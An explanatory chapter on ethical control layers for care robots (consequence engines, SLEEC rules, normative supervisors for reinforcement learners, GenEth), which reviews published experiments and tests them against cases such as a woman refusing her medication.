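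When a woman refuses her medication, whether the robot should call anyone depends on the drug, her condition and what she agreed to. In the *Virtue Ethics* simulation, a care worker remotely reviews the robot's records several times a week. An entry in those records may be enough for a single missed dose with mild effects. Several missed doses of an important drug, or signs of sudden confusion, would be a reason to contact somebody that day. Confusion would raise doubts about whether she really chose to refuse, and a person has to resolve those doubts.

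The top of the ladder doesn't fit this case, because a refusal leaves the robot nothing to block. It could keep a dispenser closed to prevent a double dose, but to overcome a refusal it would have to put the pill in her mouth. Laakasuo and colleagues (2023), in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, gave people written scenarios in which a doctor orders a human or robot nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. Participants were more accepting of nurses of either kind who respected the patient's wishes than of those who obeyed the doctor, and they found forced medication less acceptable from a robot than from a human. These preferences held whether the patient lived or died. The robot should disobey the doctor out of respect for the patient's autonomy, and the participants' judgements agree with this, although they were judging stories about somebody else's treatment.

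## Predicting harm by simulating what happens next

Waiting is the right response only if nothing serious will happen in the meantime, and the intervening governor can do little to predict that. Most of its rules test for things that have already happened, such as a voice having been loud for too long. A consequence engine instead simulates the robot's options to predict their consequences.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built one for the e-puck, a small wheeled robot. The e-puck's ordinary controller can run without the engine. When the engine is on, it repeats this loop:

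1. Copy the positions and headings of the robot, the people and any hazards into the simulator.
2. Simulate one possible action for ten seconds, assuming that everyone else keeps moving in a straight line at the same speed.
3. Score how dangerous the outcome is for the robot and for each person.
4. Do the same for every other action, then apply an ethical rule to the whole set of scores.
5. Pass the result to the controller, which uses it to select the robot's next action.

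Engineers can change what counts as a bad outcome without changing the loop. Winfield's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014) gives the example of a robot that rejects any action a safety standard doesn't allow.

### A hole in the ground

Winfield and his team explain the ethical rule with an example in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The robot has four possible actions, and the engine scores each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

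| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot avoids the hole and the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the person falls in |

If every action leaves the person equally safe, the robot chooses the one that is safest for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action with the least dangerous outcome for the person. Here her danger scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot turns right and bumps into her. A governor that prohibited hitting people under any circumstances would have vetoed the only action that helps her.

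Taken literally, the rule can allow the robot to drive into the hole needlessly. Suppose the person is walking safely past the hole, close to the robot's right side. Her scores are now 0, 0, 4 and 0. Because they aren't all equal, the robot must choose the action least dangerous to her, but three actions tie at 0, including driving straight into the hole. Comparing the person's danger first and using the robot's own danger to break ties would fix this. The e-puck's software also scored actions in other ways, which may have prevented the problem in practice.

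### Thirty actions every half second

The engine has to finish its predictions before they go out of date. The e-puck's simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds of movement, enough for about 30 actions of ten seconds each. The team placed a 6-by-5 grid of points over a square metre around the hole and the robot's goal, and treated driving to each point as one possible action.

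The e-puck relied on a laptop connected by WiFi to run the simulator and on overhead cameras to track the robots. The hole was a virtual square whose location the team had programmed in. The trials therefore tested whether the robot could predict outcomes and choose actions, but not whether it could find a hole.

In the simplest trial, the robot drove to its goal alone and avoided the hole every time. The team then added a second e-puck to stand in for a human. This second robot couldn't detect the hole and drove straight at it. In every run, once the engine predicted the fall, the first robot left its route and blocked the second robot's path, and the second robot's collision avoidance turned it aside.

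However, the rescue depended on that collision avoidance. A person may step around a small robot in her way and carry on towards the hole.

Next, the team sent two stand-in humans towards the hole at the same time, from equal distances. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) reports 33 runs. The robot rescued one stand-in in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14, although it had time to save at least one. In the failures, it set off towards one stand-in, detected the danger to the other, and kept changing direction until it was too late to save either. Small chance differences in where and when the robots started often broke the tie, and without them the robot would probably have failed more often.

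The robot hesitated because the engine started again from the current scene every half second, with no record of which rescue was under way. Starting again is useful when there is one person to rescue, because each cycle corrects errors in the last prediction, but it is a serious fault when there are two.

Winfield and his team deliberately didn't program a way to choose, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule. But the two people were interchangeable, so the team didn't need an ethicist to tell them that saving either is better than saving neither. Leaving the rule to ethicists makes more sense if the people differ in some way that might matter, such as one being a child. In *Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2015), the team considered having the robot remember its first decision and stick to it, and called this "just as bad". It would be bad if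 the robot kept to its decision after the first person was safe or beyond help, but a commitment that ended at that point would avoid most of the trouble.

### Safety scores on a humanoid

Vanderelst and Winfield moved the method to Nao robots, with one Nao again playing the human. The arena had two small tables, one of which the experimenters designated as dangerous. The ethical robot used the "human" robot's gaze direction to infer which table it was heading for, and assumed it would walk there in a straight line. The ethical robot had at most five possible actions, rather than 30: going to either table, or to one of three points along the other robot's predicted path.

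About once a second, the layer simulated each option and scored how safe it would leave each robot. In the 2016 version, Vanderelst and Winfield calculated the score as

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),

where d is the robot's final distance from the dangerous table in metres. Here a high score is good. It is about 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at half a metre. The "human" counts as safe when its score is above 0.75, which means a final distance of more than about 36 cm.

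If the "human" is safe and has given no order, the option's total is the sum of both robots' scores. Otherwise, the total is the human's score alone. The layer takes over when the best and worst totals differ by more than 0.2.

Suppose the "human" is walking to the dangerous table. If the ethical robot carries on to the other table, the "human" arrives and the total is 0.08. If the robot steps in the way, the "human" might stop a metre from the danger and the robot half a metre from the danger, for a total of about 1.00 + 0.92 = 1.92. The layer therefore sends the robot to intercept, even though the robot ends up closer to the danger than the "human" does.

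Once the "human" has given an order, the layer leaves the robot's own safety out of each option's total score. As long as the "human" isn't in danger, all options then score nearly the same, so the layer doesn't override the order, even if it sends the robot to the dangerous table. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, replaced this method with an explicit score for obedience, which counts only if the "human" is safe.

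The robot behaved as intended in all four experiments. It avoided the dangerous table when it had no reason to go there, and went there when ordered. It intercepted the "human" who was heading toward danger. When it also had orders to go elsewhere, it intercepted the "human" first and then carried them out.

These rescues relied on the ethical robot being much faster than the "human". The robot could walk at about 8 cm a second and the "human" at only 3 cm. An adult walking slowly, at half a metre a second, would be about six times as fast as the robot.

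In a test with two "humans", each walking towards a different dangerous table, the robot did something Vanderelst and Winfield hadn't foreseen. It went to save the slower one, which was farther from danger. The layer added the scores for both walkers together, and stopping the slower one presumably scored higher because the robot could do it farther from the table. The sensible plan would have been to stop the faster one first and then try to reach the other, but the layer scored one action at a time, so it never compared plans with two rescues.

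### When every option is poor

A simulator can only compare the actions it receives. If all of them end badly, the layer picks the least bad, even if a better one would have been easy to generate. In 2016, Vanderelst and Winfield therefore proposed a feedback loop that would use the layer's predictions to generate new actions. For example, if the layer predicts that opening a door will hit someone, it could add the option of warning the person first. Their experiments didn't include this loop and generated actions with a fixed procedure.

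In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues built a layer that first simulates the tasks the robot's ordinary controller proposes. If every task would leave the person too close to danger, the layer triggers a planner, which adds three new ones. These send the robot either to the earliest point on the person's path that it can reach in time or to one of two points farther along. The layer simulates these too, then chooses from the full list.

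Bremner and colleagues also stopped adding scores together, because a single total is hard for people to interpret and hard to verify. Their layer compares two options in a fixed order:

- how close the person would get to danger
- how far the robot would be from where a person ordered it to go
- how close the robot itself would get to danger

The layer compares options on the next item only if they tie on the one before. Two options that both keep the person beyond a set distance count as tied, so the robot won't disobey an order just to add a few unnecessary centimetres to that distance. Ranking the items this way also closes the gap in the e-puck's rule.

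In one demonstration, a Nao robot playing the human walked towards a dangerous object, with the safe distance set at 1.5 m. In simulation, neither of the controller's proposals would have protected the "human", and nor would the farthest of the planner's three points. The two nearer points would have, but they put the ethical robot too close to the object, so the layer chose the one that exposed the robot less. Because the simulator had misjudged the walking times, the robot arrived from the side instead of standing in the path, but the "human" still stopped.

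The team then set the layer to prefer a longer wait at the meeting point when the person was still far from danger, and reduced the safe distance to 1 m. The robot picked a later point and was standing on the path when the "human" arrived. The interception was better, but it happened much closer to the danger. Each published result is from a single run, which the team describe as representative.

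This is an improvement on a layer that can only choose from a list of actions it is given, but the planner can only propose standing in the way. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't generalize well. A robot in a home needs other options, such as speaking, switching on a light or fetching someone, and an engineer has to think of these in advance or find a method that can generate them.

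### From the hole to the wet floor

The case of the woman with Parkinson's walking towards a wet patch is close to what these engines were built for. Suppose she is three metres from the water and walks at half a metre a second. She will reach it in six seconds, within the e-puck engine's ten-second horizon. The scores below use that engine's danger scale, but the numbers are invented.

| Robot's action | Danger to the woman | Reason |
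|---|---|---|
| Stay where it is | 8 | She has fallen before and the floor is slippery |
| Stand in her way | 6 | She may trip over the robot |
| Warn her | 2 if she stops, 8 if she doesn't | It depends on whether she listens |
| Call her caregiver | 2 if he reaches her, 8 if he doesn't | It depends on where he is |

The published engines could choose only between the first two actions, so the robot would step in front of a woman with a history of falls. In the laboratory, stepping in front of the other robot worked because that robot automatically stopped or turned away.

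Adding speech would give the engine a better option, but it would then have to predict how she will respond. If p is the chance that she stops when the robot warns her, the expected danger is 2p + 8(1 − p), or 8 − 6p. This is lower than 6 when p is more than one third. A straight-line model of walking can't estimate p, which depends on whether she hears the warning, believes it and can stop in time.

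The engine may also be wrong about what she knows. Bremner and colleagues' simulator assumes that people are unaware of dangers, but she may have spilled the water herself and plan to walk around it. New readings would soon correct the predicted path, but the robot may already have spoken. It should still warn her, because a needless warning about a puddle does little harm.

The governor runs out of safety phrases after the first warning fails. A memoryless engine would do better in this respect because it scores the warning again in every cycle and so never rules it out. However, it might also make the robot restart the warning every half second.

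### What a path leaves out

Before she stands up, she is sitting at the table and shouting at her caregiver. The engine simulates two seated people and predicts that they will still be sitting there in ten seconds. In the simulation she is equally safe whatever the robot does, so the rule decides by the robot's own safety and the robot carries on as before. The governor's loudness detector is crude, but it would register the shouting.

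A finer simulation of movement wouldn't help, because it wouldn't show whether she made a choice freely or how she felt about it. Suppose she gets up, takes two steps and sits down again. She may have changed her mind, or the robot may have shamed her into it in front of her husband. Her path and her distance from the water are the same in both cases.

Vanderelst and Winfield suggest in their 2017 paper that the engine could in principle simulate feelings too, but say that the model of the human may be the hardest part of the layer to build. They hope that models for narrow purposes will be enough, and cite a nursing robot that estimates a person's comfort as it lifts her from bed. Comfort during a lift probably depends largely on posture and pressure, whereas humiliation depends on what the words mean, who is listening and what happened between the couple last week.

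They also argue that their architecture can handle a patient who refuses medicine. The robot would accept her refusal if the benefit of the drug and the harm of skipping it were both below a threshold, and otherwise keep reminding her. A health worker could supply these values, and the layer could look them up instead of simulating anything. This is practical, but it respects her autonomy only when the values are below the threshold. If the drug is important enough, the robot never stops reminding her, however clearly she has explained her decision.

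In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield points out that a robot can estimate consequences with a simulator, whereas it is much harder to see how to build one that follows duties or virtues. His argument is good for falls and collisions. For shouting, however, a rule is easier to build, since it needs only a microphone and two thresholds, while predicting the effect of a rebuke requires a detailed model of the person being rebuked. A care robot could sensibly use simulation for physical danger and rules for conduct, with danger taking priority.

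### Adding up small deviations

In both trials with two "humans", the robot would have done better with a plan that lasted longer than one action. The same problem arises more slowly in care. One reminder to sit down is harmless, but thirty in an afternoon are oppressive, and an engine that scores each reminder separately would allow them all.

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose judging the whole course of a machine's behaviour. They contrast this with governors and consequence engines, which evaluate single actions or short plans. Each norm i gets a function φ_i, which is zero or more when the machine satisfies the norm and negative when it doesn't. The deviation at any moment is

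Ψ = Σ_i α_i max(0, −φ_i),

where α_i is the weight of the norm. A machine earns no credit for doing better than a norm requires, so it can't make up for being rude by being especially safe. The total over time, which they call "mechanical guilt", is

G = Σ_t γ^t Ψ_t,

where γ is a discount factor of at most 1.

The discount makes sense for planning, where distant events are uncertain, but it is odd in a record of past conduct. If γ is 0.9, a deviation twenty steps after the start counts only 12% as much as the same deviation at the start. A robot that began the day politely and became steadily more overbearing would have a lower total than one that did the reverse. Setting γ to 1 removes the problem.

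A filter between the controller and the motors then corrects each action. If the controller proposes action u₀, the filter chooses the action u that minimizes

‖u − u₀‖² + ηΨ(u).

The first term keeps the correction small, and η sets how strongly the filter penalizes deviation. Unlike a veto, which either blocks an action or allows it, the filter may change an action too little to make it acceptable, although Batzorig and colleagues say it changes the action only as much as it must to make it acceptable. Suppose a robot wants to move at 1 m/s near a patient and the limit is 0.6 m/s. With a weight of 1 and η at 0.4, the filter slows the robot to 0.8 m/s, which is still too fast. The filter slows it to the limit only when η is at least 0.8.

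This filter also looks at just one step, and guilt doesn't appear in its formula, so it is no stricter after a hundred deviations than after one. The total of those deviations is mainly for human overseers to monitor. The weapons governor's companion, by contrast, disabled weapons as its "guilt" rose. The paper also describes a planning version of the filter that weighs expected deviations over several future steps, which comes closer to judging a whole course of behaviour.

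All the tests were in simulation. In one, the method kept a simple mathematical system inside a permitted region that it would otherwise have drifted out of. In the other, four agents crossed a shared space to reach their own goals, and the norm for each pair was to stay a minimum distance apart. The results cover 200 episodes:

| Version | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
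| No filter | 18.7% | 96.4% |
| Norms for each agent alone | 17.9% | 95.8% |
| Norms for pairs added | 3.1% | 92.2% |
| Norm against group deadlock added | 2.4% | 91.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from adding the norm about distance between agents, which is what the test measured. The versions did not differ in whether they accumulated deviations, so the results are not evidence that keeping a total improves behaviour. Batzorig and colleagues say their next priority is testing on physical robots, with direct comparisons to ethical governors. They also acknowledge that their method assumes somebody can write a function for each norm in advance, which is easy for a minimum distance but much harder for a norm against telling someone off in front of their husband.

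## Rules with exceptions enforced while the robot runs

Each SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rule has a default response followed by hedge clauses, which are "unless" conditions that replace the default with another response. Townsend and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 so that lawyers, philosophers and experts in the field could write a robot's rules in ordinary language. Most people can state a rule and list its exceptions, even for something like rudeness, which is hard to express as a mathematical function.

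In the standard example, a nursing-home resident tells a robot to open the curtains. The robot should open them unless the resident is undressed. If the resident is undressed, it should leave them closed and explain why, unless the resident is also highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

### What "unless" means

In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) say software should read "A unless B" as meaning only "if not B, then A". "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" may suggest that she misses the meeting when she is in Rome, but the speaker could add, without contradiction, that she may join remotely from there. The words "in which case" introduce what should happen when B is true.

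For a rule with trigger C₀, default response O₀ and two exceptions, this gives:

- if C₀ and not C₁, then O₀
- if C₀ and C₁ and not C₂, then O₁
- if C₀ and C₁ and C₂, then O₂

A later exception counts only if all the earlier ones are also true. Troquard and colleagues mention another way of bracketing the rule, under which the last true exception would determine the outcome regardless of the others, but they don't use it. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) recommends replacing "unless" with an explicit if-then-else structure to avoid ambiguity.

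For the curtains, both readings give the same result. If the resident is dressed and distressed, the robot opens them either way.

### Stopping in the middle of an exercise

The two readings come apart in a rule from *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, in which De Sanctis and colleagues present a system called SLEEC@run.time. Their nine rules are for a humanoid robot that helps people with diabetes through rehabilitation. One rule applies when a patient stops exercising during a training session:

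| What is true | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| The patient has finished the set | Shows the next exercise after a minute's rest |
| The patient did too few repetitions | Encourages the patient |
| The robot has also encouraged the patient already | Asks on its screen how the patient wants to continue |
| The exercise has also caused a physical problem | Says that the session is suspended and alerts a nurse |

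The robot first tries encouragement, then asks, and only then calls someone, so that it doesn't summon a nurse for a person who is just bored. The condition "already encouraged" also records that the robot has tried encouragement, which keeps it from repeating a remark that hasn't worked.

But suppose a patient pulls a muscle on the last repetition. She has finished the set, so the first exception is false and the software never checks the exception for injuries. A minute later, the robot shows her the next exercise. If she stops early because of the pain, it first encourages her to carry on. The robot's ordinary program handles severe physical problems, but a pulled muscle may not count as one. Under the other bracketing, the robot would alert the nurse in both cases. A separate rule for injuries would also work.

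### A rule for the refused dose

The same format can express most of what a robot should do about the woman who says she will skip her evening dose. Suppose she has agreed to reminders. An invented rule could read:

- IF the dose is due and she hasn't taken it, THEN remind her,
- UNLESS she has said she will skip it, IN WHICH CASE ask whether she still means to,
- UNLESS she has confirmed that she does, IN WHICH CASE record the refusal and contact nobody,
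- UNLESS she agreed beforehand that the robot would report this drug, IN WHICH CASE tell her so and message the nurse.

At five o'clock, while sorting her pills, she says she will skip the dose. The first exception now holds, but the dose isn't due until eight, so the rule requires nothing yet and the robot waits. At eight, the robot asks whether she still means to skip it. She says yes, because the pills make her feel sick. The robot records this and tells nobody, unless she agreed earlier to let it report skipped doses of this drug.

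If she answers that she was only angry, the software has to set "she has said she will skip it" back to false. Otherwise the robot will keep asking instead of reminding her. Someone also has to decide what counts as confirming, because the rule accepts only true or false, and "I suppose so" could be a considered answer or a way to end the conversation.

The rule has the same weakness as the exercise rule. If she becomes suddenly confused and forgets the dose without refusing it, the robot only reminds her. Adding confusion as a last exception wouldn't help, because that exception would apply only after a confirmed refusal of a drug she had agreed to have reported. Confusion needs its own rule, such as "IF she shows signs of sudden confusion, THEN alert the nurse".

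Time limits can make a rule like this less rigid. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) gives sample rules for an assistive robot called ALMI. If the person doesn't assent, one clause forbids the robot from calling emergency support until four minutes have passed. The ban on contacting anyone about the refused dose could also expire, for instance if she refuses the next two doses.

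### From a condition to a task

SLEEC@run.time connects rules like these to a working robot through a loop with three components:

1. The monitor takes readings from the robot's sensors and turns them into the conditions that the rules use.
2. When a condition changes, the enforcer runs the rule model, a program that contains all the rules. The model tests them together and returns the responses that apply.
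3. The executor translates each response into tasks. The robot's own software carries these out, and they replace whatever it had planned.

The loop can veto a robot's actions, and it can also make the robot speak or call a nurse when the robot had no plan to do either.

The rule model sits on a separate server, so engineers can replace it while the robot is running without changing the other components. If the woman withdraws her agreement to reminders, they could upload a new version that evening. But the monitor has to supply every condition that the rules mention, so a new rule about confusion would be useless until somebody had built a way to detect confusion.

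### What 750 correct responses measure

De Sanctis and colleagues first asked four experts whether the nine rules were clear, complete and correct. All four were academics in fields related to computer science who had published on SLEEC rules. They suggested improvements, such as a rule that the robot should encourage patients who complain of tiredness unless they prefer to exercise in silence. They disagreed about the principle behind withholding a patient's data when she had not consented. Two thought it protected her autonomy, while another saw it as a legal requirement. The interviews did not include patients or nurses, who might have asked what happens to someone who finishes a set of exercises in pain.

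At least one rule still looks wrong as printed. If a patient cares about privacy but the room is too warm, the robot should ask permission to keep the door open, "unless permission was not asked", in which case it does nothing. Read literally, the rule lets the robot ask only if it has asked before, so it never asks. The exception was presumably meant for a robot that has already asked, and the software may contain the right version.

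The team then generated 750 test cases by giving random values to the conditions in the rules, and the layer returned the expected response in all of them. The layer ran on a workstation connected by WiFi to a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot. Test software on the robot supplied the values of these conditions directly, such as whether the patient did too few repetitions, partly so that the robot's perception wouldn't influence the results.

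The expected responses also came from the rules. If a condition in a rule is reversed, the expected response contains the same mistake and the layer passes the test, even if it shows the next exercise to the patient with the pulled muscle. The 750 matches are good evidence that the software carries out the rules, but not that a camera can count repetitions or that the rules are good. The team conclude that the layer is effective at enforcing ethical principles "defined as SLEEC rules", and the tests support that claim only with the qualification.

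The layer also responds quickly, with a mean delay of 76.1 milliseconds and a maximum of 104. A woman walking at half a metre a second covers about 4 cm in the mean delay. Timing ran from when the simulated condition existed until the response arrived, so these figures exclude the time a real robot needs to recognize a wet floor and start speaking.

To test whether larger sets of rules would slow the layer down, the team generated 110 artificial sets, with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 tests on each. The time needed to run the rule model grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses, so doubling the clauses roughly quadrupled the time. Published sets are small, however. For artificial sets about the size of Autocar, a published set of 39 rules, the model took 15 milliseconds on average, so a shortage of good rules is likely to limit care robots long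 before computing time does.

Finally, the team tried the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid made by PAL Robotics. ARI displayed exercises and asked on its screen whether the user wanted to rest, stop or continue. The test showed that the software can drive a real humanoid, but it covered only one of the nine rules. The prototype also didn't implement time limits, so it couldn't yet enforce the exercise rule's one-minute rest, or the five minutes that another rule allows for gently waking a patient before the robot alerts a nurse.

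### Filtering what a trained agent may do

SLEEC@run.time works with any robot controller, including one that has learned its behaviour, but it adds responses from outside the controller. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) instead filter the options of an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step, their normative supervisor receives the agent's possible actions and removes those that would break a rule. The agent then picks the remaining action that it has learned to expect the most reward from.

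The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and in a defeasible version a stronger rule can defeat a conclusion that would otherwise hold. Designers can state which rule is stronger. They also need rules that connect an abstract prohibition to particular movements.

The team tested this with the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze eating pellets and can sometimes eat frightened ghosts for extra points. Their "vegan" rule forbids eating ghosts, and a linking rule counts a move north as eating a ghost if a frightened one is within range to the north. Over 1,000 games, an agent without the supervisor ate 1.74 ghosts per game and won 90.9% of the time. An agent trained the same way but run with the supervisor ate 0.043 ghosts per game and won 90.7% of the time.

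In an earlier test of 100 games, reported in Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues' *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the same rule prevented every violation. The longer test found about 43 eaten ghosts. The agent had trained for longer before the second test, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but 100 games were evidently too few to rule out a rare failure. In nearly all the cases that the supervisor recorded, frightened ghosts had blocked both ends of a passage and no available action was safe.

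Stricter rules reduced the agent's wins much more. When the team declared whole regions of the maze dangerous, the agent stayed out of them and lost every game, because some of the food it needed was inside. A milder version banned only the cells with the pellets that frighten ghosts. The agent could still have won without entering those cells, but it won only 13.9% of games. It had learned its strategy without the ban, so it kept ranking first a move that the supervisor had removed, and the move it ranked second was sometimes to stand still. A care robot could get stuck in the same way if its navigation software always ranked first a corridor that a privacy rule had closed.

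*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) addresses this by using the supervisor during training to determine when to punish the agent for a violation. The agent can then learn a route that never needs correcting. But changing the rules may require retraining, which a separate filter avoids.

### When two rules conflict

The woman has calmly confirmed that she refuses her evening dose, so the dose rule forbids the robot to contact anyone. An hour later she becomes confused, and the confusion rule requires it to alert the nurse.

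*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which presents a tool for checking such rules, calls this a situational conflict because it arises only in some of the situations that trigger a rule. In a vacuous conflict, triggering the rule always leads to a violation. A situational conflict is easier to overlook because each rule seems sensible on its own and the two work together on most evenings.

In SLEEC@run.time, the rule writers look for conflicts before the robot starts work and revise the rules until they find no more. Engineers can also declare that two responses must never occur together, such as opening and closing the same door, and then test the model with random inputs. For the dose, they could declare "contact nobody" and "alert the nurse" incompatible. The test should then expose the conflict, and they could change the second exception to "she has confirmed that she does and isn't confused". The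 robot would then alert the nurse and ask the woman again about the dose, which are compatible responses.

This depends on someone declaring the right pair. If no one does, the model may return both responses, and De Sanctis and colleagues describe no way to choose between them while the robot is running. The intervening governor's fixed priority order is cruder, but it would at least put safety first.

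Other tools can search a set of SLEEC rules for conflicts more systematically, but *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) notes that people without technical training find the resulting counterexamples hard to read. The people who have to decide what the rule should be often lack that training.

The normative supervisor resolves conflicts while the agent is running. If the designers have ranked the two rules, the stronger one wins. If they haven't, the logic can't establish either obligation, and the supervisor treats the situation as one in which no action complies. It then scores every available action:

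score = rules complied with − rules violated.

Neufeld and colleagues took inspiration from an ancient Indian school of philosophy, which preferred the command that conflicted with the fewest others. The supervisor forwards the action with the highest score. If several tie, the agent picks the one with the highest learned value.

Counting the rules an action follows and breaks is a poor way to choose between duties of unequal importance. Suppose calling the nurse about the confusion would follow one rule but break two, the ban on contacting anyone about the dose and a ban on calls after ten at night. Calling scores 1 − 2 = −1 and not calling scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the robot leaves a confused woman alone. The result also depends on how engineers divide the rules. If they had written the two bans as one rule, the scores would tie and the robot would choose based on its training.

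Ranking the confusion rule above the others would solve this, but somebody would have to foresee the conflict, as with SLEEC rules. For a care robot, it is probably best to search for conflicts beforehand and also keep a ranking, with physical danger at the top, for any that the search misses.

The supervisor can also apply rules about how to behave once a violation is unavoidable, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations. The team added a rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. In a recorded scene where every action risked eating a ghost, the supervisor then recommended only stopping, because moving would have broken both rules. In care, such a rule could require a robot to tell a patient when it has to message a nurse against the patient's wishes.

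The supervisor permits a violation only when it finds no compliant action, and SLEEC@run.time makes only exceptions written in advance, so neither system breaks a rule just because that would be better for the person.

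## Weighing duties and learning principles from cases

Researchers who favour principles want robots to handle cases that no rule writer foresaw. They collect judgments about particular cases, and a program learns from them how to weigh duties such as preventing harm and respecting autonomy. The program can then compare actions in cases that nobody has judged.

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe such a program, also called GenEth, and they want a consensus of ethicists to supply the judgments. GenEth followed MedEthEx, a medical adviser that handled dilemmas involving three duties, each binding unless another outweighed it. Anderson, Anderson and Armen reported that MedEthEx learned a principle from four training cases that covered the rest of the 18 possible combinations. MedEthEx only advised a nurse, who could ignore it, and Nallur notes that nobody tested it with users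 in practice.

### Scoring a refused dose

GenEth gives each action a whole number for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. Suppose the woman refuses her evening dose, which is either a mild painkiller or insulin. The robot can accept this, remind her again or notify a nurse. These scores are invented:

| Robot's action | Painkiller: preventing harm | Painkiller: autonomy | Insulin: preventing harm | Insulin: autonomy |
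|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | −1 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Remind again | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Notify a nurse | 1 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

The program compares two actions at a time by subtracting the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. An ethicist decides which is better. Suppose she gives three verdicts:

| Verdict | Difference in preventing harm | Difference in autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Painkiller: accepting is better than notifying | −2 | 4 |
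| Painkiller: accepting is better than reminding | −1 | 3 |
| Insulin: notifying is better than accepting | 4 | −4 |

Each verdict also supplies a negative example, with the signs reversed. GenEth starts from a principle so general that every action counts as preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum differences until no negative example passes. If that shuts out a positive example, it adds an alternative clause to let the example back in. For these verdicts, the result is

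Δharm prevention ≥ 3, or (Δharm prevention ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −2).

So an action is preferable if it prevents much more harm, or if it isn't far worse on either duty. The robot accepts the refusal of the painkiller but prefers to notify a nurse when insulin is refused. It can also explain its choices, because each clause can be traced to the cases that produced it.

GenEth also detects contradictions. Suppose the ethicist accepts one patient's refusal but wants a nurse called for another refusal with identical scores, because the second patient was confused. Distinguishing the two cases then requires a new feature or a wider range of scores. This is an advantage over a list of rules because the ethicist has to state how the cases differ.

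### One point outside the cases

Now suppose the dose is insulin and the phone line to the nurse is down. The robot can only remind the woman or accept her refusal. Reminding is 2 points better on preventing harm and 3 points worse on autonomy, so it falls one point short of satisfying either clause. Accepting passes, and the robot therefore lets her skip her insulin, which the ethicist is unlikely to have wanted.

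The ranking is also circular. For insulin, notifying ranks above accepting and accepting ranks above reminding, yet reminding and notifying rank as equal because each passes when compared with the other. Anderson and Anderson intend a principle to sort actions from best to worst, but no sorted list can match this ranking.

The ethicist could enter the mistake as a fourth case. But with these scores, the principle would need a separate clause for each case, making it little more than a list of verdicts. A weighted sum that counted preventing harm 1.75 times as heavily as autonomy would fit all four cases. Anderson and Anderson rejected such sums because they had proved that fixed weights can't capture every relationship between duties. Their inequalities are more flexible, but that also gives the program more ways to fit a handful of cases badly.

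A different ethicist would produce a different principle. Suppose she prefers another reminder to accepting, even for the painkiller, but agrees with the other two verdicts. That one difference over the painkiller would make the program remind the woman about her insulin as well, a drug that can kill her if she misses it.

The published principle for assisted driving has a similar problem. It came from six cases about when a car should take control from its driver, and it has five clauses. One clause makes an action preferable if it keeps the car better in its lane, whatever else happens. Another makes an action preferable if it better prevents imminent harm to people.

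Suppose a child runs into the road and the driver swerves into the next lane. Taking control to keep the car in its lane satisfies the lane clause, and leaving the driver in control satisfies the harm clause. Under the principle, the two actions are equally good, even though taking control would run over the child.

Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases don't cover every situation a driving system will meet. They call the program's answers about untested cases provisional and expect more cases to refine them. That is a fair reply for an adviser like MedEthEx, since a nurse can overrule a provisional answer, but a robot alone with a patient would act on the answer with no one there to overrule it.

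### Five ethicists and a simulated Nao

To test GenEth, Anderson and Anderson used what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which compares the program's choices with those of ethicists facing the same dilemmas. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, treatment decisions, search and rescue, and driving. Their answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases (88%), and a majority of them gave the same answer as the program on every question.

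One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that ethicist's answers, agreement was 95 of 112, or 85%. Training cases made up 60% of the questions. Agreement on those means that other ethicists share the project's verdicts, but only about 11 questions tested whether the principles work on new cases.

Anderson and Anderson think they could raise agreement by rewording the questions to reflect the ethical features more pointedly. That would probably work, partly because the new wording would direct the ethicists' attention to those features, but a robot in a living room would have no such wording to guide it.

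The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment or accept the decision. Anderson and Anderson find this disagreement less worrying because they don't expect machines to work in such a sensitive area. But a robot that gives medication reminders faces the same choice whenever a patient refuses a dose.

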